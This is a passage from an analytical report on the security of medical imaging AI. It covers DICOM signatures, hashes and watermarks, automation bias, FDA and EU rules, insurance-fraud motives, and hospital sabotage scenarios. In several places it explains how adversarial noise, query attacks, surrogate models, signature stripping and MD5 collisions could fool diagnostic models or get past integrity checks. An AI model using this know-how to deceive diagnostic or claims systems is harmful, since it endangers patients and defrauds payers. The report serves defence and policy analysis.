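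DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, has included signatures since 2001, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (2020), a review of security in the hospital systems that store and send scans. The security part of the standard, NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), defines a "creator" signature for checking that the pixels haven't changed since the image was created. Manufacturers may add one to every image but don't have to. The signature must cover the pixels, details of the equipment and the reference numbers of the image and study. It doesn't have to cover the patient's name, so unless the manufacturer includes it, someone could put another patient's name on a scan without invalidating the signature.

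Since 2000, the DICOM standard has also described how to encrypt scans in transit using TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. TLS prevents tampering on the way, but a scan that someone has already altered on a server still arrives altered. *Web-Based DICOM Viewers* points out that encryption is also optional.

### What a signature misses

A signature can't rule out tampering before the picture is taken. If someone sticks an adversarial patch on the lens or places printed instructions beside a mole, the camera still signs the picture as authentic. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues give a subtler example in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019). Rotating an image to a particular angle can change a classifier's answer, and a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle.

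A fraudulent operator controls the equipment that signs images, and can scan a different patient or photograph a forged picture on a screen. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) warns in general terms that cryptographic schemes "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity". DICOM has a separate signature for the technician or physician who authorises an image, and NEMA suggests a login or smart card to identify that person. According to RSNA, Tordjman and colleagues recommend a similar signature, linked to the technologist and attached automatically at capture. This wouldn't stop a dishonest technologist, but it would record a name for investigators to follow up.

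*In-sensor cryptographic signature generation* (2026) proposes signing data inside the sensor, which leaves less opportunity to tamper between recording and signing. That seems better suited to cameras than to CT scanners. A CT scanner calculates its slices from many X-ray measurements, so a signature on the measurements wouldn't cover the finished image.

Legitimate processing, such as compressing an image or adjusting its contrast, changes the hash just as completely as an attack does. CheXNet, for example, shrank every X-ray, so a hospital would have to verify the original before shrinking it. An intruder who controlled the computer performing these steps could alter the pixels between them.

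Forwarding an image can invalidate its signature, for instance if a system trims blank padding from a text field. Under one DICOM profile, NEMA tells systems to remove signatures that such changes may have broken and to re-sign whatever they could verify on arrival. The recipient then has to trust the archive instead of the scanner. Archives that follow NEMA's stricter profile avoid this by forwarding every value bit for bit.

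The biggest weakness of signing images is that an attacker can delete the signature. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* explains that this works wherever signed and unsigned images are both in use. Signing therefore protects a hospital fully only when the hospital can reject every unsigned image.

Watermarks, faint patterns hidden in the pixels, are harder to remove. In a study by Wang and colleagues, radiologists caught only about a third of the forgeries based on real X-rays, and the team recommends using watermarks alongside signatures and hashes. But watermarks slightly degrade the image, and no standard for them exists. They are also small pixel changes, and the PACS review warns that a network trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked images could learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease.

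### Storing hashes at capture

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme. The hospital would compute a hash of each image at capture and store it securely. Investigators could later compare it with the hash of the data the algorithm received. If the hospital kept the hashes apart from the images, an attacker would gain nothing by deleting part of the file and would have to break into the hash store too.

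At 32 bytes each, a million hashes take up only 32 megabytes. The cost comes from connecting every scanner and AI system to the store. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that elaborate verification throughout the imaging pipeline would be "extremely costly and difficult to implement in practice". The 2019 proposal is more modest, with one hash at capture and one comparison. They suggested extending the existing US rules for hospital laboratories to cover it, and argued that such a strictly regulated field could adapt well.

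As described, the scheme helps investigators after something has gone wrong. To protect the patient, the hospital would have to compare the hashes before anyone saw the model's output. Like a signature, a hash taken at capture also can't reveal fraud committed before capture.

### Why few hospitals use signatures

Specialists have described the same obstacles to signing medical images for almost 20 years. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* (2007) cited the lack of a widespread system for issuing and checking certificates. In 2020 the PACS review found that this system was still missing and that very few scanners could encrypt or sign images. Hospitals had little reason to ask for signatures that most of their other equipment couldn't handle, so manufacturers had little reason to offer them. A small computer between an old scanner and the archive can add signatures,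 but the systems that read the images still need to check them.

Even security specialists have been lukewarm about signatures. One team that recommended TLS for PACS did not recommend signatures because too many issues remained unclear, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Protecting PACS and Medical Imaging*. Clunie (2024), in *Medical Image Integrity Issues*, called integrity checks such as hashes and signatures "unusual, unnecessary, expensive" and said people usually consider reliable transport and storage sufficient. Clunie edits the DICOM standard, so his account is good evidence that signatures are rare, although these sources include no count of the hospitals that use them. It is weaker evidence that signatures are unnecessary, because reliable storage prevents accidental damage but also preserves any images an intruder adds or alters.

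The cryptography is also old. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) still allows new signatures to use the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, despite a note that MD5's inventors advise against using it. Researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. Someone who prepared a harmless image and a forged one this way could get the first signed and then swap in the second. The attacker would have to be an insider with influence over the image before signing, because finding a match for an existing scan is much harder. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, proposes modern replacements.

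### The doctor as a safeguard

A common defense proposed against all of these attacks is to have a doctor make the final decision. This can work against pixel attacks, because the doctor still sees the true anatomy and can overrule the model. But a forged image misleads the doctor too, as it did in the blind CT trial, so the hospital would need other evidence, such as a biopsy or a repeat scan.

A doctor can catch an error caused by a pixel attack only by looking at the image in time and reaching an independent opinion. Some software decides which scans a doctor reads first. If it marks a brain haemorrhage as normal, the doctor may see a genuine image several hours too late. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that an attacker could choose borderline cases, on which specialists already disagree. A reviewer would then have no clear error to find.

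Doctors also tend to follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, and 12 of these ratings were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

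| Radiologists | AI rating correct | AI rating wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how many cancers they would have missed, because the scale has several steps and not every error changes a patient's treatment. But the experiment may understate the danger from an attack. About a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, which should have made readers suspicious, while a hospital's model might be right for months before anyone attacks it.

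Some studies find that radiologists trust AI too much, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that they gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. Review by a doctor therefore offers some protection against pixel attacks, but it is unreliable. It would probably work better if doctors recorded their own reading before seeing the model's, but this would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save.

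### What US regulators ask for

Neither US nor EU law yet requires makers of medical imaging software to test it specifically against adversarial examples or prompt injection.

The binding US rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022. The section covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Their makers must have processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security and submit a plan to address vulnerabilities discovered after the product goes on sale. Many of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices that the FDA has authorised fall under this rule.

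FDA's cybersecurity guidance of February 2026 gives nonbinding recommendations on how to comply. The tests it lists include penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the device, and fuzz testing, which feeds software corrupted or random data to see whether it fails. The list doesn't mention adversarial examples or prompt injection. An adversarial X-ray is a valid file with ordinary pixel values, so a device could pass every listed test and still misdiagnose an image altered with PGD. However, FDA presents the list as incomplete and asks manufacturers to show that their protections work against the threats they have identified. A manufacturer that includes adversarial examples in its threat model should therefore test for them.

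In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks manufacturers to address several AI-specific threats, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. These include data poisoning and "model evasion", another term for attacks with adversarial examples. The law firm's list does not include prompt injection.

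The draft is labeled "Not for Implementation" and was still not final in late 2026. FDA had earlier put it on its B-list of documents to finish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made it a top priority for the following 12 months. The final version won't be binding either, but reviewers can press a company on these points. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in AI-specific security questions from FDA since the draft appeared, even about products that don't connect to the internet. The firm sells advice on such questions, and its examples concern training data and privacy more than adversarial images.

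Rules on prompt injection are further away. As of June 2026, FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the category that includes vision-language models. In August FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the agency plans to draft guidance within its 2027 fiscal year. A doctor who uploads a scan to a general chatbot is using software that FDA hasn't reviewed for diagnosis. FDA probably wouldn't review an insurer's program for approving claims, because the agency has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a medical device.

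### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act lists adversarial examples as such inputs. Prompt injection arguably fits the description too, though the Act doesn't name it. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most software that helps diagnose disease from images.

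These duties do not apply yet. The Act as adopted would apply them to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028. Since August 2025, the Act has required adversarial testing only from makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and that requirement concerns large-scale risks to society, not mistakes in reading a scan.

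Article 15 also doesn't specify which attacks a device must withstand, how large a perturbation budget to allow or how often an attack may succeed. Technical standards will have to settle these questions, and the answers could decide whether a product passes. For instance, the adversarially trained pathology models of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues would look robust at a budget of 0.0015 and fail at 0.1.

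## Insurance fraud as a motive

Every defence costs money, so hospitals and insurers need to know who would attack a medical model and why. Finlayson and colleagues gave a detailed answer in 2018 that focused mostly on billing. They cited an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and they called it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would start using models to confirm some diagnoses before paying for treatment. Anyone who could secretly change a model's output could then change which claims were paid.

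### Three hypothetical frauds

The main example of this motive is a dishonest dermatologist. American insurers generally pay dermatologists for each procedure, which rewards unnecessary surgery. One dermatologist in Florida went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 needless procedures. An insurer could try to prevent this by running every skin photograph through a classifier and paying for surgery only if it detected melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could then add adversarial noise to photographs of harmless moles so that the classifier labeled them as melanoma.

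The 2019 article in *Science* by Finlayson and colleagues describes how the fraud might escalate. At first the dermatologist would send in photographs of other patients' moles. Adding adversarial noise to the images would become worthwhile only after the insurer started checking that each photograph showed the right patient.

Such checks are possible because retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Software could compare a new image with the patient's older ones, or search past claims for the same person's image under another name. The 2018 paper argues that both checks would block substitution but not adversarial noise, because the noise doesn't change the identifying features.

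The second example is a drug company. Cancer trials often measure how much tumour is visible on chest scans, and a regulator might one day require that a model measure it. The company could add noise to the scans taken after treatment so that the drug appeared to work, and could even release the scans publicly later. A lot of money would be at stake, as the paper cites a median revenue of up to $1.67 billion for a cancer drug only four years after approval. The *Science* article adds that some researchers might alter scans to help a borderline product that they believed would save lives.

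In the third example, the insurer is the attacker. Suppose government rules require it to cover eye surgery for every patient a model diagnoses with diabetic retinopathy. The insurer could reduce the number of operations it pays for by adding noise to mildly positive photographs.

The trial and insurer examples depend on rules that Finlayson and colleagues only imagined regulators adopting. An insurer could also save money more easily by refusing claims and paying only the people who appeal. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, quotes an older study of American physicians that mentions suspicions of this practice.

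The dermatology example is easier to test because insurers already demand evidence for many claims. It makes sense for the fraudster only if all of the following are true:

- The insurer's decision depends on a model that reads the image.
- The claimant controls the file that the model receives.
- The attack works on a model that the claimant has never seen.
- No cheaper lie would get the same payment.
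- No later audit catches the fraud.

### Do insurers let models read images?

Some dental insurers probably use software to read the X-rays that dentists send to justify crowns and other expensive work. At least two companies sell it. Overjet's software automatically approves claims that meet an insurer's guidelines, according to Dentistry Today, a trade publication. Pearl's software looks for defects in the images, rates each claim as strong, moderate or weak, and recommends approval or review, according to a product announcement on InsuranceNewsNet.

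These are vendors' descriptions, and they don't show how many claims insurers pay without a person looking at the X-ray. Overjet also tells insurers that human reviewers are consistent with one another only 60% of the time, but it has an interest in that figure because it sells software meant to fix the problem. Still, when the software approves a claim by itself, the payment depends on a model reading an image.

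Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is a less convincing case. In January 2026 it launched WISeR, a six-year pilot in six states. Technology companies review requests for a few services with a history of fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and electrical nerve stimulators. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS wants automatic approvals wherever possible, but a clinician must review every refusal. This would suit a fraudster, who wants the request approved without anyone looking at it.

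But WISeR doesn't appear to analyse images. CMS asks for visit notes and "relevant lab or imaging results". The American College of Radiology's *WISeR Model Checklist* tells practices to include imaging reports, which are radiologists' written findings. Neither document mentions a model that analyses the scans. Falsifying the notes would therefore be a better way to cheat WISeR than altering a scan.

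China's national health insurer is testing image-reading software on a larger scale. In June 2026 it announced a competition for models that detect cancer and other diseases in eight types of scan. Under the rules in the National Healthcare Security Administration's *全国医保影像 AI 识图大赛公告（更新版）*, a model had to pass an authenticity test before it could advance. It had to distinguish images of real people from images of fake bodies and non-human objects, and recognise duplicate and spliced images. The test didn't include adversarial noise. An insurer presumably tests for the frauds it meets or expects, so this is some evidence that it doesn't see invisible changes as a pressing problem.

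The competition attracted 1,332 teams, according to Xinhua's *新华智见丨让算法从赛场走向诊室* (2026). One finalist, a hospital team working on mammograms, built a tool that flags suspicious images and passes them to a human reviewer at the insurer. If the tool flagged an image, a fraudster would also have to get past that reviewer. Another team added noise to its training images to cope with differences between hospitals' scanners, which isn't the same as training on attacks.

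### Control of the file and access to the model

In dentistry, the claimant clearly controls the file, because the practice takes the X-ray, exports a copy and sends it to the insurer. Joerg Haist of Dentsply Sirona, which makes dental X-ray equipment, told Dentistry Today that the original stays protected in the practice's database but an exported copy is not protected. Digital signatures could protect exported copies, but they are rare even in hospitals.

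An insurer with access to the original images could compare them with the ones it receives. China may be moving in this direction. Its national insurer had indexed 349 million imaging records by March 2026 (Long, 2026, *推进跨省秒调阅 全国医保影像索引已上传3.49亿条*), but the stated purpose is to let hospitals in different provinces share scans, not to catch fraud. The comparison also wouldn't detect a scan that a hospital altered before archiving it.

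Attacking an unseen model is harder. In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, attackers did little damage when their own model had a different network design and was trained on different data. An attacker could instead use a query attack, submitting claims and learning from whether the insurer pays. A busy dentist might submit as many claims in a year or two as a typical query attack needs, but these attacks send many slightly different versions of one image, and an insurer would surely notice a practice submitting images of the same tooth hundreds of times.

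Dentists may also be able to buy something similar to the insurer's model. Pearl's *Claimcheck* describes a product for dental practices that looks for problems in a claim before they submit it. If a vendor used the same image model for dentists and insurers, a dishonest dentist would have a much better surrogate than the outsider in the experiments had. This is only a possibility, but insurers should ask their vendors whether they do this.

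### Cheaper lies

The scenario is weakest on the question of cheaper lies, because insurance fraud with medical images is well documented and the methods are crude.

Scott Charmoli, a dentist in Wisconsin, persuaded patients that they needed crowns, broke their teeth with his drill and took X-rays of the damage. He sent the X-rays to insurers, which assumed the images showed the teeth before treatment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Finds Grafton Dentist Guilty of Healthcare Fraud and False Statements* (2022), he billed over $4.2 million for crowns between 2016 and 2019. A judge sentenced him to 54 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022).

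None of the defences in the previous sections would have stopped Charmoli. The X-rays were genuine and showed the right patients, a signature from the X-ray machine would have been valid, and a model that reported a broken tooth would have been correct.

The closest case to an image attack is that of William Gardner, a dentist in New Mexico. A complaint accused him of sending the insurer Delta Dental an X-ray that someone had altered to show advanced decay. Dentistry Today reported that a federal court affirmed this in 2021. However, the passage it quotes about the image is an allegation from the complaint, and the ruling concerned Gardner's attempt to stop the state from revoking his licence, so the alteration is not an established fact. The state dental board had acted in 2019 after accusations that included fraudulent claims and treating patients while suspended, according to Becker's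 Dental's *New Mexico dentist accused of unlicensed dentistry, tax fraud enters plea deal*.

In China, investigators found that Hongqiao Hospital in Wuxi had invented hospital stays. *Wuxi hospital accused of rampant fraud* (Wang, 2024) reports that a doctor wrote false records to fit each patient's health, and an ultrasound technician added matching images copied from real patients. Each record brought in 5,000 to 8,000 yuan, or about $700 to $1,100. A radiologist at the hospital also found radiological diagnoses with no scans attached, according to China Daily (2024). *Wuxi hospital fined and shut down due to illegal use of funds* (Zou, 2024) reports that the authorities fined the hospital 58.95 million yuan and revoked its licence. China Daily also reported that an official circular described similar conduct at a rural hospital in Huainan, where some CT reports were completely fake.

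The table compares the better documented cases and adds one that Pearl described to Dentistry Today. Pearl sells fraud detection, so it is an interested party.

| Case | What the claimant relied on | Sign of fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charmoli, Wisconsin | Genuine X-rays of teeth he had broken | Among the top 5% of Wisconsin dentists for crowns, in one insurer's data |
| Gardner, New Mexico (alleged) | An X-ray with decay added | Otherwise identical to an X-ray he had already sent |
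| Unnamed dental provider (Pearl's account) | One X-ray of a toothless mouth for almost 40 patients | Software matched the images |
| Hongqiao Hospital, Wuxi | Other patients' ultrasound images | A doctor at the hospital told the media |
| Health centre in Xingguo, Jiangxi | 34 chest X-rays, 16 with no machine record | Only two patients, in about five months |

The Xingguo case shows how little effort some fraudsters make. The two patients were in hospital for a slipped disc and inflamed gums, neither of which calls for a chest X-ray. West China Second University Hospital's *党风廉政及行风教育* (2023) reprints the case from China's anti-corruption authority.

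Other frauds require no images and no understanding of how any model works. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a Los Angeles dentist admitted billing insurers about $3.85 million for care that he knew nobody had provided, and they paid about $1.42 million of it, or about 37%.

Where an insurer does require an image, visible forgery has been possible for decades. In a 1999 study, researchers added decay, fractures and other problems to dental X-rays and sent them to insurance companies, which approved every claim, according to DrBicuspid's *Study*. In a different experiment, dentists identified manipulated X-rays correctly only 56% of the time, Dentistry Today reports. A visible forgery can also convince a human reviewer, who would see nothing wrong with the tooth if the dentist had only added adversarial noise.

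Visible forgery also weakens the argument about patient-specific features. Finlayson and colleagues compared noise with substituting another patient's image, but a fraudster can instead edit a small part of the right patient's image. The forged X-ray alleged in Gardner's case would have passed an identity check because everything except the decay came from the same patient. Image generators have since made such edits easier and more convincing. Noise is still better against an insurer that checks identity and looks for signs of editing, but only if the insurer's software doesn't also detect the noise.

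There is no known case of insurance fraud by invisible perturbation. The *Science* article acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had yet found an attack of this kind in health care, and none seems to have come to light since. This doesn't prove that it has never happened, because a successful attack would be hard to notice and few insurers are likely to be looking for one. But few insurers rely on a model to read images, and much simpler frauds work, so there is little reason to suspect many undetected cases.

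The cases above don't involve AI-generated medical images either. Recamara (2026), in *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect*, reports that health insurers are strengthening their defences against a growing threat of synthetic fraud. Insurers benefit from stricter checks on claims, so their warnings are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

In the clearest allegation of fraud with generative AI, US authorities say a group based in the Philippines trained AI systems to sound like elderly Americans when insurers phoned about suspicious claims. The New York Post reported the allegation in its investigation *Criminals scamming billions from Medicare using fake AI voices, hacking data* (2026). If it is accurate, the group used AI to get past a human check, not to fool a medical model.

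### What an audit would find

Adversarial noise leaves evidence of fraud, because an auditor who opens the file sees a healthy tooth or a harmless mole next to a bill for treatment. Finlayson and colleagues thought that a dermatologist who kept to borderline cases could avoid this problem and continue the fraud "in perpetuity".

Auditors could probably still detect this kind of fraud. A dermatologist who uses only borderline moles would need an unusual number of borderline patients to perform thousands of needless operations. Adding noise to an image also doesn't hide the number of claims. Charmoli performed more than 700 crown procedures every year from 2015 to 2019, and over 1,000 in each of the first two years. GAO's *Medicare* (2026) describes how Medicare uses data analytics to look for fraud. Auditors can also interview patients and staff, and a staff member exposed the fraud in Wuxi.

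On the other hand, audits can take years to catch even careless people, and fraudsters interfere with them. In another US case, a dentist's billing manager gave Medicare's auditors false information, according to the SMP Resource Center's *Dentist, Billing Manager Sentenced*. So a small fraud that used only borderline images might well go undetected for a long time. But it would bring in much less money than the frauds in the table, which would make the technical effort harder to justify.

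Adversarial attacks could become a more realistic form of insurance fraud if insurers block the simpler methods. Pearl's software for insurers already compares each image with those from earlier claims, which should stop a dentist from using one X-ray for 40 patients. If insurers also add identity checks and detectors for edited images, and let models approve more claims, fraudsters will have more reason to use invisible noise. The *Science* article predicted this escalation, and insurers are still dealing with its early stages.

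### Upcoding

The most common way to cheat an insurer is to change the billing codes. Upcoding means billing for a more expensive diagnosis or service than the patient's case justifies. Finlayson and colleagues call the practice "rampant", and their 2018 paper cites a finding that some doctors bill the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time. The paper also suggests that upcoding is arguably itself an adversarial attack, because the claimant searches for inputs to the insurer's software that produce a higher payment.

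Some billing meant to influence insurers is not clearly dishonest. In one example from the *Science* article, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing for the syndrome's component conditions instead, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim would be accurate, but the doctor would have chosen the codes to get the claim approved.

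Software could search for the combination of codes that brings the highest payment or the lowest risk of refusal. Companies already sell lawful tools with a similar purpose. Pearl's product for dental practices detects "undercoding", where a practice bills for less than it could. In May 2026 Pearl announced another tool that will choose the most relevant images for a claim, attach them and write remarks tailored to each procedure and insurer.

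Such tools may simply help honest dentists get paid for work they have done, but they show that claimants will pay for help in shaping what an insurer sees. This supports the general argument that influencing an insurer's decisions is profitable, but not the specific prediction about pixel attacks, because changing codes and written remarks is easier than altering an image.

### When is it an attack?

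Slee objects to calling all of this an attack. Professionals who work with automated systems often have to adjust what they enter to get a sensible result. When Ontario introduced software to decide welfare claims, for instance, caseworkers learned to enter data so that its decisions came closer to their own reading of the client's needs and the law. Slee calls this a workaround and notes that it has the same form as an adversarial example.

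Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the original input, $x'$ the changed input and $y$ the true diagnosis. Then

$$\text{attack: } f(x) = y,\; f(x') \neq y \qquad\qquad \text{workaround: } f(x) \neq y,\; f(x') = y$$

Changing a model's input is an attack if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and a workaround if it corrects a wrong answer. Researchers in a laboratory can tell the two apart because they know the right answer, $y$. In a clinic, $y$ may be unknown, so people can observe only that someone changed the input and the answer changed. Knowing the person's intent isn't enough to tell them apart either, because a doctor may sincerely believe that the model is wrong and be mistaken.

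Slee adds that a model sorts images in a space with so many dimensions that every image lies close to a boundary between diagnoses, so the problem is not confined to a few unusual cases. But this confuses how easily a small change can alter the model's answer with how unsure doctors are of the diagnosis. Doctors can still be sure that a plainly harmless mole is harmless, even if a slightly altered image of it would fool the classifier.

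When a mole's diagnosis really is uncertain, an insurer may not be able to judge the single case but could still learn something from many. With only two possible diagnoses, reversing a model's answer corrects it exactly when the model was wrong. If a classifier is right about 88% of the time, like the one Finlayson and colleagues attacked, and a doctor reverses its answers at random, only about 12% of the reversals will be corrections and the rest will introduce errors. A doctor who reversed answers only with good reason would do much better, and biopsies of the removed moles would show the difference over a few hundred patients.

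Slee also objects on political grounds that treating billing as a security problem, with the doctor as the most likely attacker, adopts the viewpoint of the insurer or of the company that sells the insurer its model. In Slee's view, the image hashes that the *Science* article proposed would prevent workarounds along with attacks, and would reduce doctors to supervised data-entry staff who couldn't resist an insurer's attempts to pay less.

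The *Science* article already acknowledges much of this. It says that many attacks could come from a wish to provide good care, and gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose patient desperately needs an opioid painkiller that an insurer's risk model would block. The doctor types in phrases or codes chosen to get the prescription approved. The article also describes the metabolic syndrome advice as a moral grey zone, and says that the true diagnosis is often ambiguous and that insurers want to minimise payments just as doctors want to maximise them.

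But these concessions don't affect its recommendations, which deal with tampering by people who submit data and don't cover how a doctor could challenge a model that is wrong. Slee is right about that gap. The 2018 paper was more balanced in one respect because it included the insurer that suppresses positive eye scans. The concern has some basis in WISeR, where the companies that review requests earn a share of the money their reviews save. CMS tries to offset this incentive with audits, penalties for wrongful refusals and a right of appeal.

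Slee's case against hashes is weaker than the case against the insurance fraud framing. A hash would stop a doctor from secretly altering an image after capture, but the doctor could still appeal, explain the diagnosis in writing or ask for a human reviewer. An open challenge, unlike a hidden change, also gives the insurer a chance to fix the model. A hash could also protect patients from an insurer. If the insurer altered an eye photograph to avoid paying for surgery, the image would no longer match the clinic's hash.

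## Sabotage of hospitals and training data

A dishonest dentist already controls the X-rays that an insurer receives, but a saboteur usually has to gain access to someone else's images. Bortsova and colleagues expected that most outsiders would first have to breach the hospital's systems, whereas employees already have access. Someone with enough access to alter a scan can also do other damage, often with less effort. A sabotage scenario is therefore convincing only if altering the scan achieves something for the attacker that easier methods don't.

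### Reasons to alter a scan

In the CT-GAN paper, Mirsky and colleagues listed the attacker's possible goals as murder, terrorism, swinging an election, removing a leader, taking someone's job, sabotaging research and extortion. In the hospital scenarios, the attacker has to change the scan after the scanner produces it and before the radiologist reads it. To do this, the attacker must control the scanner's workstation, the image archive, the network between them or the radiologist's own computer.

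An attacker could kill a chosen patient by erasing the signs of a disease from a scan so that the disease goes untreated. This works only if the patient is ill and has a scan at the right time. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that an attacker could arrange the scan, for example by impersonating the patient's doctor or tampering with routine lab results. But an attacker who can do that hardly needs CT-GAN, because false lab results alone can lead to the wrong treatment, and swapping the names on two patients' scans doesn't require an image generator.

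In the election scenario, the attacker instead adds cancer to a candidate's scan to make the candidate withdraw. Mirsky and colleagues argue that fear would be enough to cause this, since even a growth that doesn't need immediate surgery means months of follow-up scans. However, the candidate would have to withdraw before a biopsy or a scan at another hospital contradicted the first scan, and a prominent politician would presumably get a second opinion quickly.

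In one imagined extortion scheme, an attacker alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. A hospital without signatures or clean backups would have to distrust its whole archive. But the attacker could make the same threat after altering a single scan as proof, or none at all. In an ordinary ransomware attack, the attacker encrypts files and demands payment for the key, which requires no medical knowledge and stops the hospital's work at once.

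Random alterations could also discredit a hospital by making its doctors miss cancers or treat healthy people. Mirsky and colleagues don't list this as a separate goal, but it could result from revenge attacks, which they do list. The errors might take months to discover, and many would look like ordinary misdiagnoses. An attacker could embarrass the hospital immediately by publishing stolen patient records instead.

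A hostile state that wanted to disrupt a whole health system would need access to many hospitals, and with that access it could simply shut them down. Altering scans makes more sense for a state that wants to harm a few people without anyone noticing, because secrecy is tampering's main advantage over easier attacks.

### Image servers open to the internet

Some attackers wouldn't need to break in to reach medical images. *More Than 45 Million Medical Images Openly Accessible Online* (2020) reports on a six-month search by the security company CybelAngel, which found the images on more than 2,140 unprotected servers in 67 countries. The analysts used no hacking tools, and some login pages accepted a blank username and password. Many files also contained the patient's name, birth date and diagnosis.

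The number of patients was probably much smaller than 45 million, because each slice of a CT scan is usually a separate file. If every file had come from a 600-slice scan, there would have been 75,000 scans. The true number of scans must be higher, since an ordinary X-ray produces only one or two files.

Two later studies counted DICOM servers exposed to the internet. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, used a search engine for internet-connected devices and found 3,627 in over 100 countries in November and December 2025. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, scanned the internet themselves in January 2026 and got responses from 6,646 addresses that appeared to run DICOM software. They removed 2,625 as probable decoys or other false positives. Of the remaining 4,021, 3,979 accepted a connection without a username or password.

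Honeypots, which are fake servers that researchers set up to watch attackers, can distort these counts. Huq and Alves's total includes 526 servers that appeared to run an image viewer called OsiriX, 321 of them in a version from 2009. Yaben and colleagues learned of 147 honeypots that imitate OsiriX, so some of the servers with the 2009 version may be fake, although Huq and Alves tried to filter out honeypots.

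For ethical reasons, Yaben and colleagues sent each server only a connection request and a test signal, so they don't know how many of the 3,979 servers hold patient images or would let a stranger change those images. They also tested six DICOM products in their own laboratory. With the basic installation, anyone who could connect could use every DICOM operation the software offered, including storing new files. They linked only five of the exposed addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, but their method of identifying owners misses many.

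About half of the exposed services had become unreachable by April. The researchers think most of these disappeared because servers were temporary or addresses changed, not because anyone fixed the problem. After they notified the people responsible, fewer than 5% of the changes they observed made a service meaningfully safer.

Open servers are easy to find. To see what visitors do on them, Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues (*DICOMHawk*, 2026) ran decoys on a university network and in two commercial data centres between June 2025 and August 2026, stocked with public, anonymised scans and invented patient details. Over 424 days, with a gap of up to two months in the logs, the decoys received 9,889 DICOM connections. Visitors searched the records 26 times, asked for one study and uploaded nothing. One university address sent 15 of the searches, probably for a research project.

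Replacing a scan through DICOM would involve an upload, so the absence of uploads is some evidence that casual intruders don't tamper with images. But it is weak evidence about attackers who target a particular patient, because they would go to that patient's hospital and have no reason to visit a decoy.

### A test in a working hospital

Mirsky and colleagues tested whether an intruder could reach the scans inside a hospital. With the hospital's permission, they intercepted and manipulated scans leaving its CT scanner, using a medical dummy in place of a patient. The scanner sent the dummy's images over the network twice, and the team could read both transmissions, although one was supposed to be encrypted.

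Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 doctors and other staff. They reported the weaknesses to the hospital and its software supplier.

The test covered only one hospital, in 2019 or earlier, so it can't show how many others were equally vulnerable. But the team learned by asking that hospitals often left internal image traffic unencrypted. An intruder who has a doctor's username and password may be able to read or change a patient's records directly instead of forging a scan.

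### What attackers do to hospitals

The attacks that hospitals report are mostly ransomware and data theft. According to an American Hospital Association summary of FBI figures (AHA, 2026), US health care suffered 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in 2025, more than any other sector. Financial services came second with 447 incidents in total. The AHA's cybersecurity adviser attributes the vast majority of the ransomware attacks to foreign gangs hoping for a large payment.

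In 2024, health organisations reported 592 hacks of patient data to the US health department, according to AHA. The hacks affected a record 259 million Americans, 190 million of them through a single ransomware attack on the company Change Healthcare. Yaben and colleagues note that the attacks on Change Healthcare and the hospital group Ascension that year forced hospitals to cancel procedures, divert ambulances and keep records by hand.

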